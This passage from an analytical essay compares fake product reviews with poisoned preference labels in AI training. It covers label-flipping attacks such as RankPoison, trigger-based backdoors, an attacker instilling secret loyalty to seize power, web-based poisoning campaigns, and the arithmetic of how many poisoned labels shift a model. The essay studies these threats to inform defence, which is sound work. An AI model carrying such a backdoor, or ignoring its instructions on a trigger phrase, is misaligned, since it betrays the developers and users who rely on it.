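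This gives an attacker more control than a fake reviewer has. In the medicine example, attackers who wrote their own prompts could spend all 1,000 labels on the medicine. They would then have labeled about 91% of the roughly 1,100 items on the topic. The hotel's attacker has to compete with 50 existing ratings. Attackers who write prompts could also include a phrase that nobody else uses, and so supply every label on items that contain it. Rando and Tramèr's simulated backdoor attack relied on this ability. The attackers still couldn't write the responses, which the model generated.

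Anthropic chose this design because it hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne quotes the company's researchers as saying that they chose annotators mainly for the "sophistication and variation" of their dialogues. They didn't filter annotators by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. But when each item has a single annotator, others can correct a bad label only indirectly, through labels on other items that train the model differently, and there are no such items on a topic that only the attackers write about.

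Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could choose the prompt and another rank the responses. If the attackers wrote 1,000 prompts about the medicine but the software gave each one to a random annotator for ranking, they would label only about 11 of the 1,100 items on the topic, which is 1% again. Duan and colleagues describe weaker attackers who supply the material and let honest annotators label it, and splitting the tasks would not stop them.

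In 2026, expert workers often write the items themselves. The Mercor workers who wrote prompts, golden outputs and rubrics had more control than Anthropic's annotators did in 2022, because they also wrote the text that the model learns from. Their reviewers could judge the quality of each task, but might not notice that the same worker kept writing about one medicine.

### Goals that need no particular item

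Some attackers wouldn't care which items the software assigned them. RankPoison, the attack in *RLHFPoison*, makes a model's answers longer on any topic, which would raise costs because AI companies commonly charge by length. The attacker can flip the label on any pair in which an honest annotator would prefer the shorter response.

The choice of item still made a difference. RankPoison searches the whole dataset for suitable pairs, first setting aside those where a flip would do the most damage to the model's safety training and then picking those with the biggest difference in length. An annotator with a random queue can't do that. As a comparison, the researchers also flipped labels at random among pairs where people had preferred the shorter response. Both methods changed 5% of the data:

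| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Answers classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| Random suitable pairs flipped | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| Pairs chosen by RankPoison flipped | 85.6 | 9.9% |

The random flips added a little less than half as much length and did more harm to the model's safety, which would make the attack easier to notice. So random assignment would weaken this attack but not stop it. Attackers would also have to label more pairs. If honest annotators preferred the shorter response in half of all pairs, attackers would have to label 10% of the project to flip 5% of it.

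Other studies of label flipping also let the attacker choose which labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes random noise from an attacker who "strategically selects which comparisons to corrupt" in a fixed dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can change only the label "arguably the most realistic" threat, yet its method looks for the smallest set of flips that would have the same effect on the reward model. Someone who can choose flips from an entire dataset has the access of a vendor employee or a hacker in the vendor's database. Results from such attacks therefore overstate what an annotator could do when assigned comparisons at random.

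Random assignment also does little to protect common subjects. *RLHFPoison* includes a backdoor version of the attack that makes answers longer only when a question begins with "How". Somewhat less than a quarter of the prompts in the dataset begin that way. If the share were a fifth, an attacker with 1,000 random items would receive about 200 suitable prompts, compared with one about the medicine.

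Overlap still protects against goals like these, at least on clear-cut pairs. But RankPoison keeps the pairs whose two responses get the most similar scores from an unpoisoned reward model. Honest annotators probably disagree on many of those pairs, and when they do, a vote of three gives little protection.

### Which projects can claim random assignment

A vendor can fairly claim random assignment if an annotator's share of any topic tends to match their share of the whole project, which the vendor can check in its own records. In the medicine example, an annotator who has labelled 300 items should have seen the medicine about 0.3 times on average. If they have seen it ten times, they have almost certainly found a way to choose which items they label.

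To pass that test, a project needs prompts that come from someone other than the annotator who ranks the responses, software that assigns them from the full pool, and a limit on skipping. If it relies on majority votes, it also has to prevent linked accounts from labeling the same item. The OpenAI project that Cox describes takes its prompts from real users, but the dashboard doesn't show how much contractors can choose. Anthropic's 2022 dataset doesn't qualify, and neither do projects on which experts write their own prompts. A specialist project can qualify if it assigns prompts at random among its specialists, but what matters then is the attackers' share of that small group. One malicious chemist among 24 would label about four of every 100 chemistry items, even if the vendor employed 30,000 other people.

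## Whether an attacker can see the effect

An attacker who gets onto an annotation project and receives suitable items still has to judge how many poisoned labels are enough. Someone who buys false ratings can see their effect on the product's page, but an annotator usually can't see how their labels affect the model. This makes annotation safer, because attackers have to submit more poisoned labels and can't easily learn from their failures. The protection is weaker if they can predict the effect or test the finished model.

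### What each attacker sees

Suppose an attacker wants the displayed score of the hotel with 50 ratings to fall below 4.0. Four one-star ratings bring the average to 3.96, which the site rounds to 4.0. A fifth brings it to 3.91, which the site rounds to 3.9, so the attacker can stop. If the site then deletes two of the ratings, the displayed score returns to 4.0 and the count drops from 55 to 53, so the attacker knows to replace them. This may take only a few days, although the attacker may never find out whether the hotel lost any bookings.

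An annotator's label goes into a batch. Under the typical contract Lambert describes, the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and may not train on the data it keeps until weeks later. Some labels probably never reach a model. Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

Workers seldom know who the client is, so they often don't know which model to watch. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, adds that projects go only by code names. One worker, Ernest, marked to the millisecond when people in recorded conversations started and stopped speaking. He guessed that he was helping chatbots talk more naturally.

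This secrecy is incomplete. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's first article know they are rating ChatGPT. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach at Mercor may have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. An attacker who obtained that material might learn who the client was, but not how any label had affected a model.

An attacker can't learn much from being dismissed. Chris, another Mercor worker in Dzieza's feature, sometimes saw a colleague mention on Slack that a task had run over time, and by the next day the colleague was gone. A poisoner could likewise be dismissed for being too slow. According to the document Cox obtained, reviewers don't tell suspected AI users what gave them away, because that would help them hide it. Withholding that information would also make it harder for a poisoner to learn from being caught.

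### The cost of not knowing

Suppose an attack needs somewhere between 50 and 500 false entries, and every number in that range is equally likely. An attacker who can see the effect stops as soon as the attack works, and so uses 275 entries on average. An attacker who can't see it has to choose a number in advance. The chance that k entries will be enough is:

P(success) = (k − 50) / 450

Committing to 275 entries gives only a 50% chance of success. A 95% chance takes 478 entries (50 + 0.95 × 450 = 477.5, rounded up), which is 74% more than the first attacker's average.

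The attacker needs the extra entries because the range is wide. If the attacker knew that the number required was between 250 and 300, the average would still be 275, but a 95% chance of success would take only 298 entries, 8% more than the average. An attacker who can predict the effect well therefore needs few extra entries to make up for not seeing it.

Occasional checks also help the attacker. If the attacker could check after 200 entries and again after 350, the attack would be equally likely to succeed by the first check, between the two checks, or after the second check but by the 500th entry. The attacker would submit 350 entries on average and always succeed, whereas an attacker with no checks would have to submit all 500 to be certain of success. But the attacker would have to stay on the project while the developer trained and released a model, and the developer would have to keep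 using the earlier labels. The contract Lambert describes lasts six weeks, which is probably too short.

A bigger disadvantage is that the attacker learns nothing for the next attempt, which starts from the same range of 50 to 500. A buyer whose ratings vanish can switch to another seller, but a poisoner who sees no change in a model can't tell whether they supplied too few labels, other annotators outvoted them, the developer discarded the labels, or nobody trained a model on them. More labels would help in the first case but not in the last.

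An attacker who saw a poor result could try another method, which matters because the best method varies a lot. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which labels to flip in order to raise or lower a reward model's score for a target. No method was best across all the tests, which used simulated robots, Atari games, product reviews and chatbot safety data. One simple way of choosing labels was the best of its type in the game Qbert and the worst in Breakout. With 10% of the labels flipped, the best attack succeeded about 90% of the time on one simulated robot but only slightly more than half the time on two others.

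In some other kinds of machine learning, feedback to the attacker can make a far bigger difference than 74%. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who alter the rewards of a program that learns by trial and error. In one example, the program should learn to walk right along a row of five positions to a goal, but the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left end. If the attacker can see the program's current estimate of each move's value, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of positions. The corresponding bound for attackers who can't see those estimates grows exponentially. For comparison, 20 squared is 400, while 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. The faster attack works only if the attacker can make larger changes to the rewards and targets only a few positions.

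*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) measured a similar effect on programs that repeatedly choose among several options with uncertain payoffs. A program's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best possible. In one setting, a program trained against attackers who couldn't adapt had a regret of 14.1 against such attackers, but 44.6 against attackers who could. Training against adaptive attackers instead nearly eliminated the difference, with regrets of 19.6 and 21.5 respectively.

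Seeing the effect can also make up for not knowing how the system works. In the same kind of problem, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attacker who watches the payoffs and doesn't need to know which algorithm the program uses. This attacker has to alter the payoffs only a little more than one who knows every option's true average payoff.

All three papers study programs that keep learning as new rewards arrive, a setting more like a shop's recommendation system than like annotation. Zhang and colleagues say that attacking a stored batch of data is easier because the attacker has all the data at once, but an ordinary annotator can see neither the rest of the data nor the program as it learns.

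### Questioning the finished model

An annotator who is still being paid can infer only that the vendor hasn't caught them, not that their labels changed anything. The self-described saboteur in Cox's reporting didn't know whether their labels had any effect.

A released model gives better evidence, because the attacker can query it. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies attackers who want a model to reveal private records from its training data. In one version, they contribute a small set of samples but can't observe the training, so they can only query the model after its release. In another version, many participants help train a shared model in rounds, which is called federated learning. A malicious participant can query the model after a round, which is much closer to watching a hotel's score.

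How much an attacker can learn by questioning a model depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor is easy to test. If it works nine times out of ten, and the same behaviour otherwise appears in 1% of answers, three prompts containing the trigger would usually be enough to tell whether the backdoor is there. Not knowing the client's name is a small obstacle, since the attacker can try the trigger on every major public chatbot.

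A general bias is much harder to trace. Suppose the old version of a chatbot recommends a certain medicine in 30% of relevant answers, and the new version does so in 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the attacker would need about 8,400 answers from each version. Software could collect them, but they wouldn't show what caused the change, because the developer has probably also changed the other training data and perhaps the model itself. The cleanest test would be to train the same model again without the poisoned labels, which only the developer can do.

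### Predicting the effect

Attackers can also test their methods on open models and public preference datasets. Wu and colleagues tested attacks developed on a substitute reward model, without knowledge of the real model's design. On simulated robots, these attacks did about as well as those designed with full knowledge. Some simpler methods needed no information about the model. Success fell fairly slowly as the attacker knew less of the dataset, though the researchers tested this only on the robots and Atari games. Their chatbot experiments assumed the attacker could see all the data.

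A good rehearsal could narrow the attacker's range from 50–500 to closer to 250–300. Rehearsal would be less reliable for a commercial chatbot, because its preference data compares responses from the developer's latest models. The attacker would also have to guess how many other labels the developer had and which ones it discarded.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published in May 2026, considers an attacker who knows enough to need no feedback. The idea behind it is that flipping a label changes its push on the score difference by the same amount whatever the model currently predicts. In the earlier example of two cover letters, the model gave A a 69% chance of being preferred, so a label for A pushed the score difference up by 0.31 and a label for B pushed it down by 0.69. Flipping the label therefore changed the push by 1. If the model had given A 90%, the pushes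 would have been 0.1 and 0.9, and the flip would still have changed the push by 1.

The paper proves a similar result for DPO with a simple "log-linear" model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip changes the gradient (the direction and size of the push on the model's parameters) by a fixed amount, v. An attacker can calculate v for every label before training begins, and then look for a set of flips that satisfies:

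sum of v over the flipped labels = −g

Here g is the gradient the honest labels would produce at the model the attacker wants. If the label flips cancel g exactly, training ends at that model.

In one experiment, the researchers took 50 comparisons from a public dataset and defined the target as the result of flipping seven of them. Both of their search methods found the same seven. The resulting model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. This setup guaranteed that a solution existed, which a real attacker couldn't assume.

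This attacker needs to know every comparison in the dataset, every label and the features the model uses. According to the paper, access to the features is a limiting assumption, and in more general models the effect of a flip usually depends on the model's current parameters. An attacker would then have to know or estimate those parameters, which only the developer can see.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* also assumes an annotator who has the whole labelled dataset. Its theorems let the attacker choose any value from 0 to 1 for the share of annotators who prefer a response. With three labels per item, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a single annotator can change it by only 1/3. The paper discusses this gap and tests its effect in experiments. An annotator who has labelled 300 items out of 100,000 knows far less than the attackers in these two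 papers.

### What the developer sees

The developer may not notice the effect either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test data may hardly change. Wu and colleagues argue that even an accuracy drop of more than 10% might not make preference data look suspicious, because people's preferences differ so much.

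The developer has the labels and can train a second model without a particular annotator's. But it needs some reason to suspect that annotator, and for a backdoor it also has to discover a trigger that the attacker already knows. On a rating site, the attacker, the site and the hotel's owner all see the same score, and the owner will probably complain about five one-star ratings in a week. Nobody except perhaps the manufacturer routinely checks a chatbot's advice about a particular medicine.

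## Who gains from a false rating or a false label

A seller who buys false ratings profits from extra sales and can compare that gain with the cost. Most people who might want a poisoned label would find it much harder to benefit from one. They would also find it hard to buy one, because an annotator can take the money and label honestly without the buyer finding out. Annotation is therefore safer from people who expect a return on their spending, but not from annotators who get what they want just by submitting the label.

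### The market for five-star reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed sellers buying false ratings on Amazon, which most earlier researchers could only infer from suspicious patterns. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had roughly 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, although the same people often belonged to several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

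The assistants picked requests more or less at random, found the products on Amazon, and sampled about 1,500 of them between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers tracked each product's reviews, price, search position and sales rank, along with the reviews of 2,714 competing products. Few of the sellers were trying to rescue a bad product or launch a new one. When the researchers first saw a request, the median product had been on sale for 156 days and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5. Almost none of the products came from a well-known brand.

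A reviewer bought the product, posted five stars, and then got the price back through PayPal. About 15% of products also carried a cash bonus, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. The seller could read the review on Amazon before sending any money.

After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating of each week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5, but the gain started to fade after two weeks and had mostly gone after four. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers, and many sellers cut their prices and advertised more at the same time, so these figures alone don't measure the effect of the reviews.

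Amazon accidentally provided a better test when it deleted an unusually large number of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then and so got little or no increase in reviews. The researchers compared these with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon ranks its best seller number 1, so a product's rank number rises when its sales fall relative to others. Sales of the 74 products kept falling, and their rank numbers rose by about 22%, while the other products' rank numbers fell by about 16%. The false reviews therefore did increase sales.

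The increase didn't last once sellers stopped buying reviews. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary by the same researchers, puts the weekly average rating at 4.4 when recruiting ended and 4.1 eight weeks later, which is lower than before recruiting began. Sales also fell, and one-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting started. Two months after their sellers stopped buying, more than 20% of these products' new ratings were one star. One-star reviews written after the campaigns tended to use words such as "broke" and "waste money", whereas earlier ones were more often about some peculiarity of the product. He and colleagues conclude that the sellers were mostly using false ratings to pass off poor products, although some economic theory had predicted that good products would gain more from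 them.

### Breaking even on one review

He and colleagues also worked out how many extra sales pay for one false review. Suppose a seller lists a product at $25, pays $15 to make it, and gives Amazon a commission of 8%. Refunding a reviewer costs $27.37, including sales tax and PayPal's fee. Amazon passes on $23 from the reviewer's purchase, and the reviewer keeps a product that cost $15. An ordinary sale earns the seller $25 − $15 − $2, or $8. So:

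extra sales needed = (27.37 + 15 − 23) / 8 = 19.37 / 8 ≈ 2.4

The seller would need 8.1 extra sales per review if the product cost $20 to make, but only half a sale if it cost $5. Sellers therefore need fewer extra sales when goods are cheap to make and sell at high prices, which fits the complaints about quality.

Suppose the seller with the $15 product buys ten reviews for about $194 and gets the average increase of four sales a week. Even if none of the extra buyers were paid reviewers, the seller would need just over six weeks to recover the money, and might lose money because the increase may not last that long after a short campaign. The seller with the $5 product would need less than two weeks.

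A later paper, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), uses a more detailed method, estimating how much each extra good review adds to demand for as long as it stays up. For most of the products that had bought reviews, the first one would pay for itself within a few quarters. For products that had not bought any, a first purchase would pay for itself within two years in only about half of cases, partly because these products already had more and better reviews. But Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, on average more than 100 days after posting, so a review that needs three quarters to pay for itself may be deleted before then.

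Both papers find that false bad reviews of a competitor are a poor investment. The seller would have to refund the full $27.37 and would receive nothing from Amazon, because the competitor made the sale. Customers put off by the reviews might also buy from a third seller.

The legal risk has grown since the Facebook study. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, the US Federal Trade Commission introduced rules in October 2024 with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. At $8 a sale, the seller would need 6,500 sales to pay one fine of that size. Sellers abroad probably worry less, and most of the sellers whose location He and colleagues could identify were in China. Amazon seldom removed the products or banned the sellers in their sample.

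### Who pays for the seller's gain

Gandhi and colleagues simulated the same market with and without false reviews. False reviews raised dishonest sellers' profits by 25% and lowered honest sellers' profits by 4.7%. Shoppers lost an average of $0.15 each according to the paper's results, or $0.24 according to its overview. They lost mainly by choosing worse products, although some gained because honest sellers cut their prices to compete. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger loss, about $0.12 for every dollar spent. In its experiment, 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products, one of them inferior, on a site that resembled Amazon. The experiment measured the direct effect of being misled, with no honest sellers able to lower their prices in response.

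It is less clear whether Amazon gains from false reviews. In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if false reviews disappeared, because it takes a commission on the sales they produce. In the 2025 version, they conclude instead that false reviews ultimately harm the platform, though they still find that Amazon has limited incentives to police them.

An AI developer has no such conflict, since it earns no commission on a poisoned label and ends up with a worse model. Its vendors may be closer to Amazon's position. A vendor paid by the number of labels it delivers loses money in the short run by discarding bad ones, although it could lose the whole contract if the client noticed them.

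### Who might want a poisoned label

A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products more often. Suppose 50,000 people a month ask a chatbot which phone charger to buy, and poisoned labels raise the share of answers that recommend one company's charger from 30% to 32%. If one in 50 of the 1,000 extra recommendations led to a sale with a profit of $8, the company would gain $160 a month. Enough accounts to control 1% of the labels on a large project might cost $7,000, which the company would need almost four years to recover. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

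The result would be very different for a medicine that earned $5,000 per patient, since 20 extra patients a month would bring in $100,000. But a drug company would have far more to lose if someone exposed the scheme. On Amazon, well-known brands were almost never among the buyers of false reviews, at least in the groups the researchers could join.

The company also could not use a label to favour its charger if neither of the model's two responses mentioned it. An annotator who writes ideal responses could mention the charger, but a reviewer could then see the advertisement.

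A government that wanted chatbots to repeat its claims would face the same limit, since a label can reward a claim only when the model makes it. But because it wouldn't need to earn back what it spent, it could pay for many accounts and wait years for a result. It could also use its own employees instead of hiring strangers. If the annotators lived in its territory, the vendor could do little beyond closing their accounts. The suspected North Korean operatives at Mercor show that such access is plausible, although if their job was to earn wages, poisoning labels would have put those wages at risk.

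Someone who wants a backdoor could gain the most. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give advanced AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they help the attacker seize power. A more modest backdoor might make a company's AI assistant ignore its instructions when a certain phrase appears. The attacker can test for either backdoor once the model is public, whereas the charger company can't easily test for a two-point change. To benefit, the attacker also needs somebody to use the model for something important, in a place where the trigger can reach it. If the developer ever found the trigger, it could search its training data for the phrase and see which accounts had labelled those items.

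### People who gain without changing the model

An annotator who mislabels out of conviction can gain something even if the labels don't affect the model. The anonymous contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst response, out of guilt about the work, doubted that it made much difference. But whatever relief the contractor felt came as soon as they submitted the label, and the vendor still paid them. The secrecy that would discourage a company from investing in poisoned labels therefore wouldn't deter this kind of annotator.

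At other times the contractor chose at random, which probably has a much smaller effect. For the pair of cover letters where 70% of honest annotators would pick A, an honest annotator has a 30% chance of picking B, compared with 50% for someone who chooses at random and 100% for someone who always picks the worse letter. Choosing the worse letter deliberately therefore raises the chance of a B label by 70 percentage points, while choosing at random raises it by 20. But if one of 300 annotators always picked B, the overall share for B would rise only from 30% to about 30.2%, so the contractor's doubts seem reasonable. The account shows that a motive for bad labels need not involve money, though one anonymous person's account can't show how common such motives are.

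A far more ordinary motive is to save effort. An annotator who finishes an hour's paid work in 20 minutes by guessing gains 40 minutes whether or not the model changes. One contractor who lost their job for using AI told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. People who trade accounts for wages also want the pay. None of them is poisoning labels in the strict sense, because they don't care what the model learns.

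Their labels can still do damage, especially when the shortcut is a chatbot. People who guess at random make errors in both directions, many of which cancel out. If a hundred annotators all ask the same chatbot which response is better, their errors will tend to agree, and the reward model may learn the chatbot's preferences as though a hundred people held them. The main risk to the worker is dismissal, and one of Cox's sources called using AI "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly.

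### Why poisoned labels are hard to sell

Most Amazon sellers can't write hundreds of convincing reviews themselves, so false ratings on that scale depend on strangers who will post them for money. Sellers can trust these strangers because the reviews are public and sellers refund the purchase only after the review appears. If a reviewer posts nothing or gives three stars, the seller keeps the money.

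Suppose someone offers an annotator $5 for each label that favours a certain answer. The buyer can't look the labels up, so the annotator can label honestly, say the job is done, and collect the money without risking dismissal. A buyer who realises this will offer much less, or nothing. The secret ballot discourages vote-buying in the same way, because a voter can accept a bribe from one party and vote for another.

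A screenshot would give the buyer little assurance, because the annotator could fake it or change the answer afterwards. Even a genuine one wouldn't show that the developer had kept the label and trained on it. Paying only when the model changes doesn't solve the problem either, because a small change in the model's answers is hard to detect and every annotator on the project could claim credit for it. Annotators who did submit the poisoned labels would also have to wait months for their money and trust an anonymous buyer to pay.

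An attacker can avoid the problem of checking that others did the work by running the accounts personally or employing people who have reason to obey. The manager who told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that he ran 40 accounts already assigned work to a team, and could presumably have told them how to label. A government could do the same with its staff. Such a group might even sell its services, but its customers would then have trouble checking that it had done anything.

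Backdoors are a partial exception, because a seller could show one working in a released model before taking payment. But the seller might also have sold the trigger to other people, and the developer's next model might not respond to it.

### Cheaper ways to influence a model

If poisoned labels are expensive and hard to check, someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers may do better by publishing false claims on the web. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page ranked its author first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claims.

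The journalist needed no interview or contract to publish the page, chose its topic, and could see the result the next day. In these respects the page is much more like a false rating than a poisoned label. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching the web when someone asked, and hadn't trained on it, despite the title of Schneier's post. If so, the effect would end when the page disappeared or search engines stopped showing it. The journalist also chose a subject nobody else had written about, whereas a page praising one phone charger would have to compete with thousands of others.

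Marketers already try to get brands into AI answers, a practice they call "generative engine optimisation" (GEO). In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a director at the market research company Kantar says that Reddit has an above-average influence on GEO because it is a community where people talk to each other. Planting praise there is very close to posting fake reviews, except that the praise is also meant to influence chatbots' answers.

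Opponents of AI have also tried to poison models through the web. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to bad training data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says its members want to damage it. Nobody outside the project seems to know how many sites have joined, or whether AI companies can filter the data out.

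An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, some of them may have had better access to training data than any annotator, and still preferred a method that the public could join. It is certainly easier to recruit people in public. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Its greatest success appears to have been getting the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

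Poisoned web text can also affect training. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. An attacker could instead alter a model whose weights are public. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, did this in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews (2026) in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*. But her method changes only one copy, which an attacker would have to persuade people to use instead of the original.

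A company or government that wants chatbots to repeat a particular claim has a strong reason to use these alternatives instead of poisoning annotation. Text planted on the web can introduce a claim that the model has never made, which an ordinary label can't do. Someone who wants to change how a model behaves, such as which requests it refuses or how much it flatters people, has less reason to avoid annotation, because developers use preference labels to set such behaviour. Planted web text would change that behaviour only if its effect lasted through the later training on those labels.

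The cheaper routes also matter little to people who already work as annotators. An outsider has to spend $7,000 on accounts before submitting a poisoned label on a large project, but the contractor who spoke to Cox was already being paid to annotate. Making a deliberately bad choice took that contractor no more work than making an honest one, while building a website would have taken an evening.

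## How one false entry affects scores and models

The effect of one dishonest label depends on how far it moves the reward model and how many later scores or responses it affects. A false rating and a poisoned label carry about the same weight relative to the honest entries around them. The label usually affects far more scores or responses, because a reward model scores every response with the same parameters. But some rating systems also spread the effect of a false rating well beyond the rated product.

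### A false rating in an average

If a product has n ratings with a mean of m, adding k false five-star ratings changes the mean by:

change = k(5 − m) / (n + k)

Ten false five-star ratings added to 100 ratings with a mean of 3.8 raise the mean by 10 × (5 − 3.8)/110, or about 0.11 stars. If the product already had 10,000 ratings with the same mean, they would raise it by only about 0.001 stars. Ten false one-star ratings added to the original 100 would lower the mean by 10 × (3.8 − 1)/110, or about 0.25 stars. In each case, only one product's average changes.

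### One flipped label in a reward model

In the simplest kind of reward model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length or whether it contains an apology. Training adjusts the weights. For each pair of responses, let d be the list of numbers obtained by subtracting the other response's features from the preferred response's. The margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's, which equals the weighted sum of the numbers in d.

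As in the earlier cover-letter example, flipping a label changes its push on the margin by 1, so it changes the push on the weights by d. Before the flip, the pushes from all the labels cancelled out, which is why training had settled. Afterwards there is an extra push of −d, and the weights move until the other labels balance it. The curvature of the loss, H, measures how strongly those labels resist:

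H = sum over all pairs of p(1 − p) d d′

Here p is the probability that the model gives to one of the two responses, and d′ is the list d written as a row instead of a column, so that d d′ is a square table with a row and a column for every feature. To a first approximation, the flip changes the weights by −H⁻¹d, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. For any other pair, with feature differences t, it follows that:

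change in margin ≈ −t′H⁻¹d

The quantity t′H⁻¹d is large when the two pairs share features that few other labels involve, and zero when they share none and the other labels don't link their features indirectly. The flip therefore affects every pair that shares features with the flipped one, including pairs that no annotator has seen.

The formula is a special case of an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. To find biased labels, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the general version to reward models built on a language model, in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. The standard derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. In their experiments, each label's push was also a list of about 42 million numbers,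 so H would have had more than a quadrillion entries, and they had to approximate its inverse.

### Rare features and common ones

In the earlier example of a project with 100,000 items, 100 concerned one medicine. Suppose one response recommends the medicine and the other doesn't in 50 of those, and that annotators preferred the recommendation in 40 of the 50. If nothing else consistently separates the responses, the reward model learns a margin of ln(40/10), or 1.39, in favour of recommending the medicine, which corresponds to an 80% probability that the recommendation is preferred.

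For this feature, H is 50 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8, so the formula predicts that one flip will lower the margin by 1/8, or 0.125. The exact answer is close, since ln(39/11) is 1.27, a drop of 0.12. Fifteen flips leave 25 labels on each side and a margin of zero. That is 0.015% of the data. (The formula would put the effect of 15 flips at 1.9, which is too much. H rises from 8 to 12.5 as the labels become more evenly split, so each flip moves the margin less than the one before.)

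Now suppose a feature such as bullet points separates the responses in 50,000 of the pairs, and annotators again prefer it 80% of the time. H is 8,000, one flip lowers the margin by 0.000125, and an attacker needs 15,000 flips to reach zero. A rare feature is like a product with few reviews. Changing 15 votes turns 40 likes and 10 dislikes into a tie, but it barely affects a product with 40,000 likes and 10,000 dislikes.

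Flipping one label changes the model's predictions by a total of one choice, whether the feature is rare or common. With the rare feature, the predicted probability falls from 80% to 78% in each of 50 pairs, and 50 × 0.02 is 1. With the common feature, it falls by 0.00002 in each of 50,000 pairs, which also adds up to 1.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for models with linear features. Suppose a developer pools everyone's labels, and the finished model receives the same mix of prompts as the annotators did. The model's overall effect on people's welfare is then the same as if, for every prompt, someone drew an annotator at random and followed that person's choice. In such a lottery, no label has more than its fair share of influence. The result applies to the total over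 all prompts, so the model's choice on a particular prompt can still differ from the annotators'. The result is also only approximate if training changes the features, as it often does in a neural network.

How far a label moves the model depends on how many other labels involve the same features, but the number of answers it affects depends on how often those features come up in use. On a shopping site, the products that most people look at also tend to collect the most ratings. A developer has to decide in advance which prompts to have labelled, so a topic with few labels may still come up often. If the medicine later got into the news and accounted for 1% of a chatbot's ten million daily answers, those 50 labels would influence 100,000 answers a day.

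The figure of 15 flips understates how many labels attackers would have to submit. An annotator submits labels in place of someone else's rather than changing honest ones, and honest annotators would have rejected the recommendation 20% of the time anyway. Attackers would therefore have to label about 19 of the 50 pairs, on average, to bring them to an even split. If software assigns items at random, they would have to label 37.5% of the whole project, the same share as for bullet points. Rarity therefore helps only attackers who can choose items or write their own prompts.

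### From the reward model to the responses

The main model's training can amplify a small change in the reward model. If reinforcement learning fully solves the problem described earlier, with β as the penalty on drift, it multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(margin/β). When β is 0.1, the exponent is ten times the margin. The table assumes that the main model was initially equally likely to recommend the medicine or not.

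| Labels flipped | Labels for and against the recommendation | Reward model's probability | Main model's probability of recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 10 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 30 and 20 | 60% | 98% |
| 13 | 27 and 23 | 54% | 83% |
| 15 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 17 | 23 and 27 | 46% | 17% |
| 20 | 20 and 30 | 40% | 2% |

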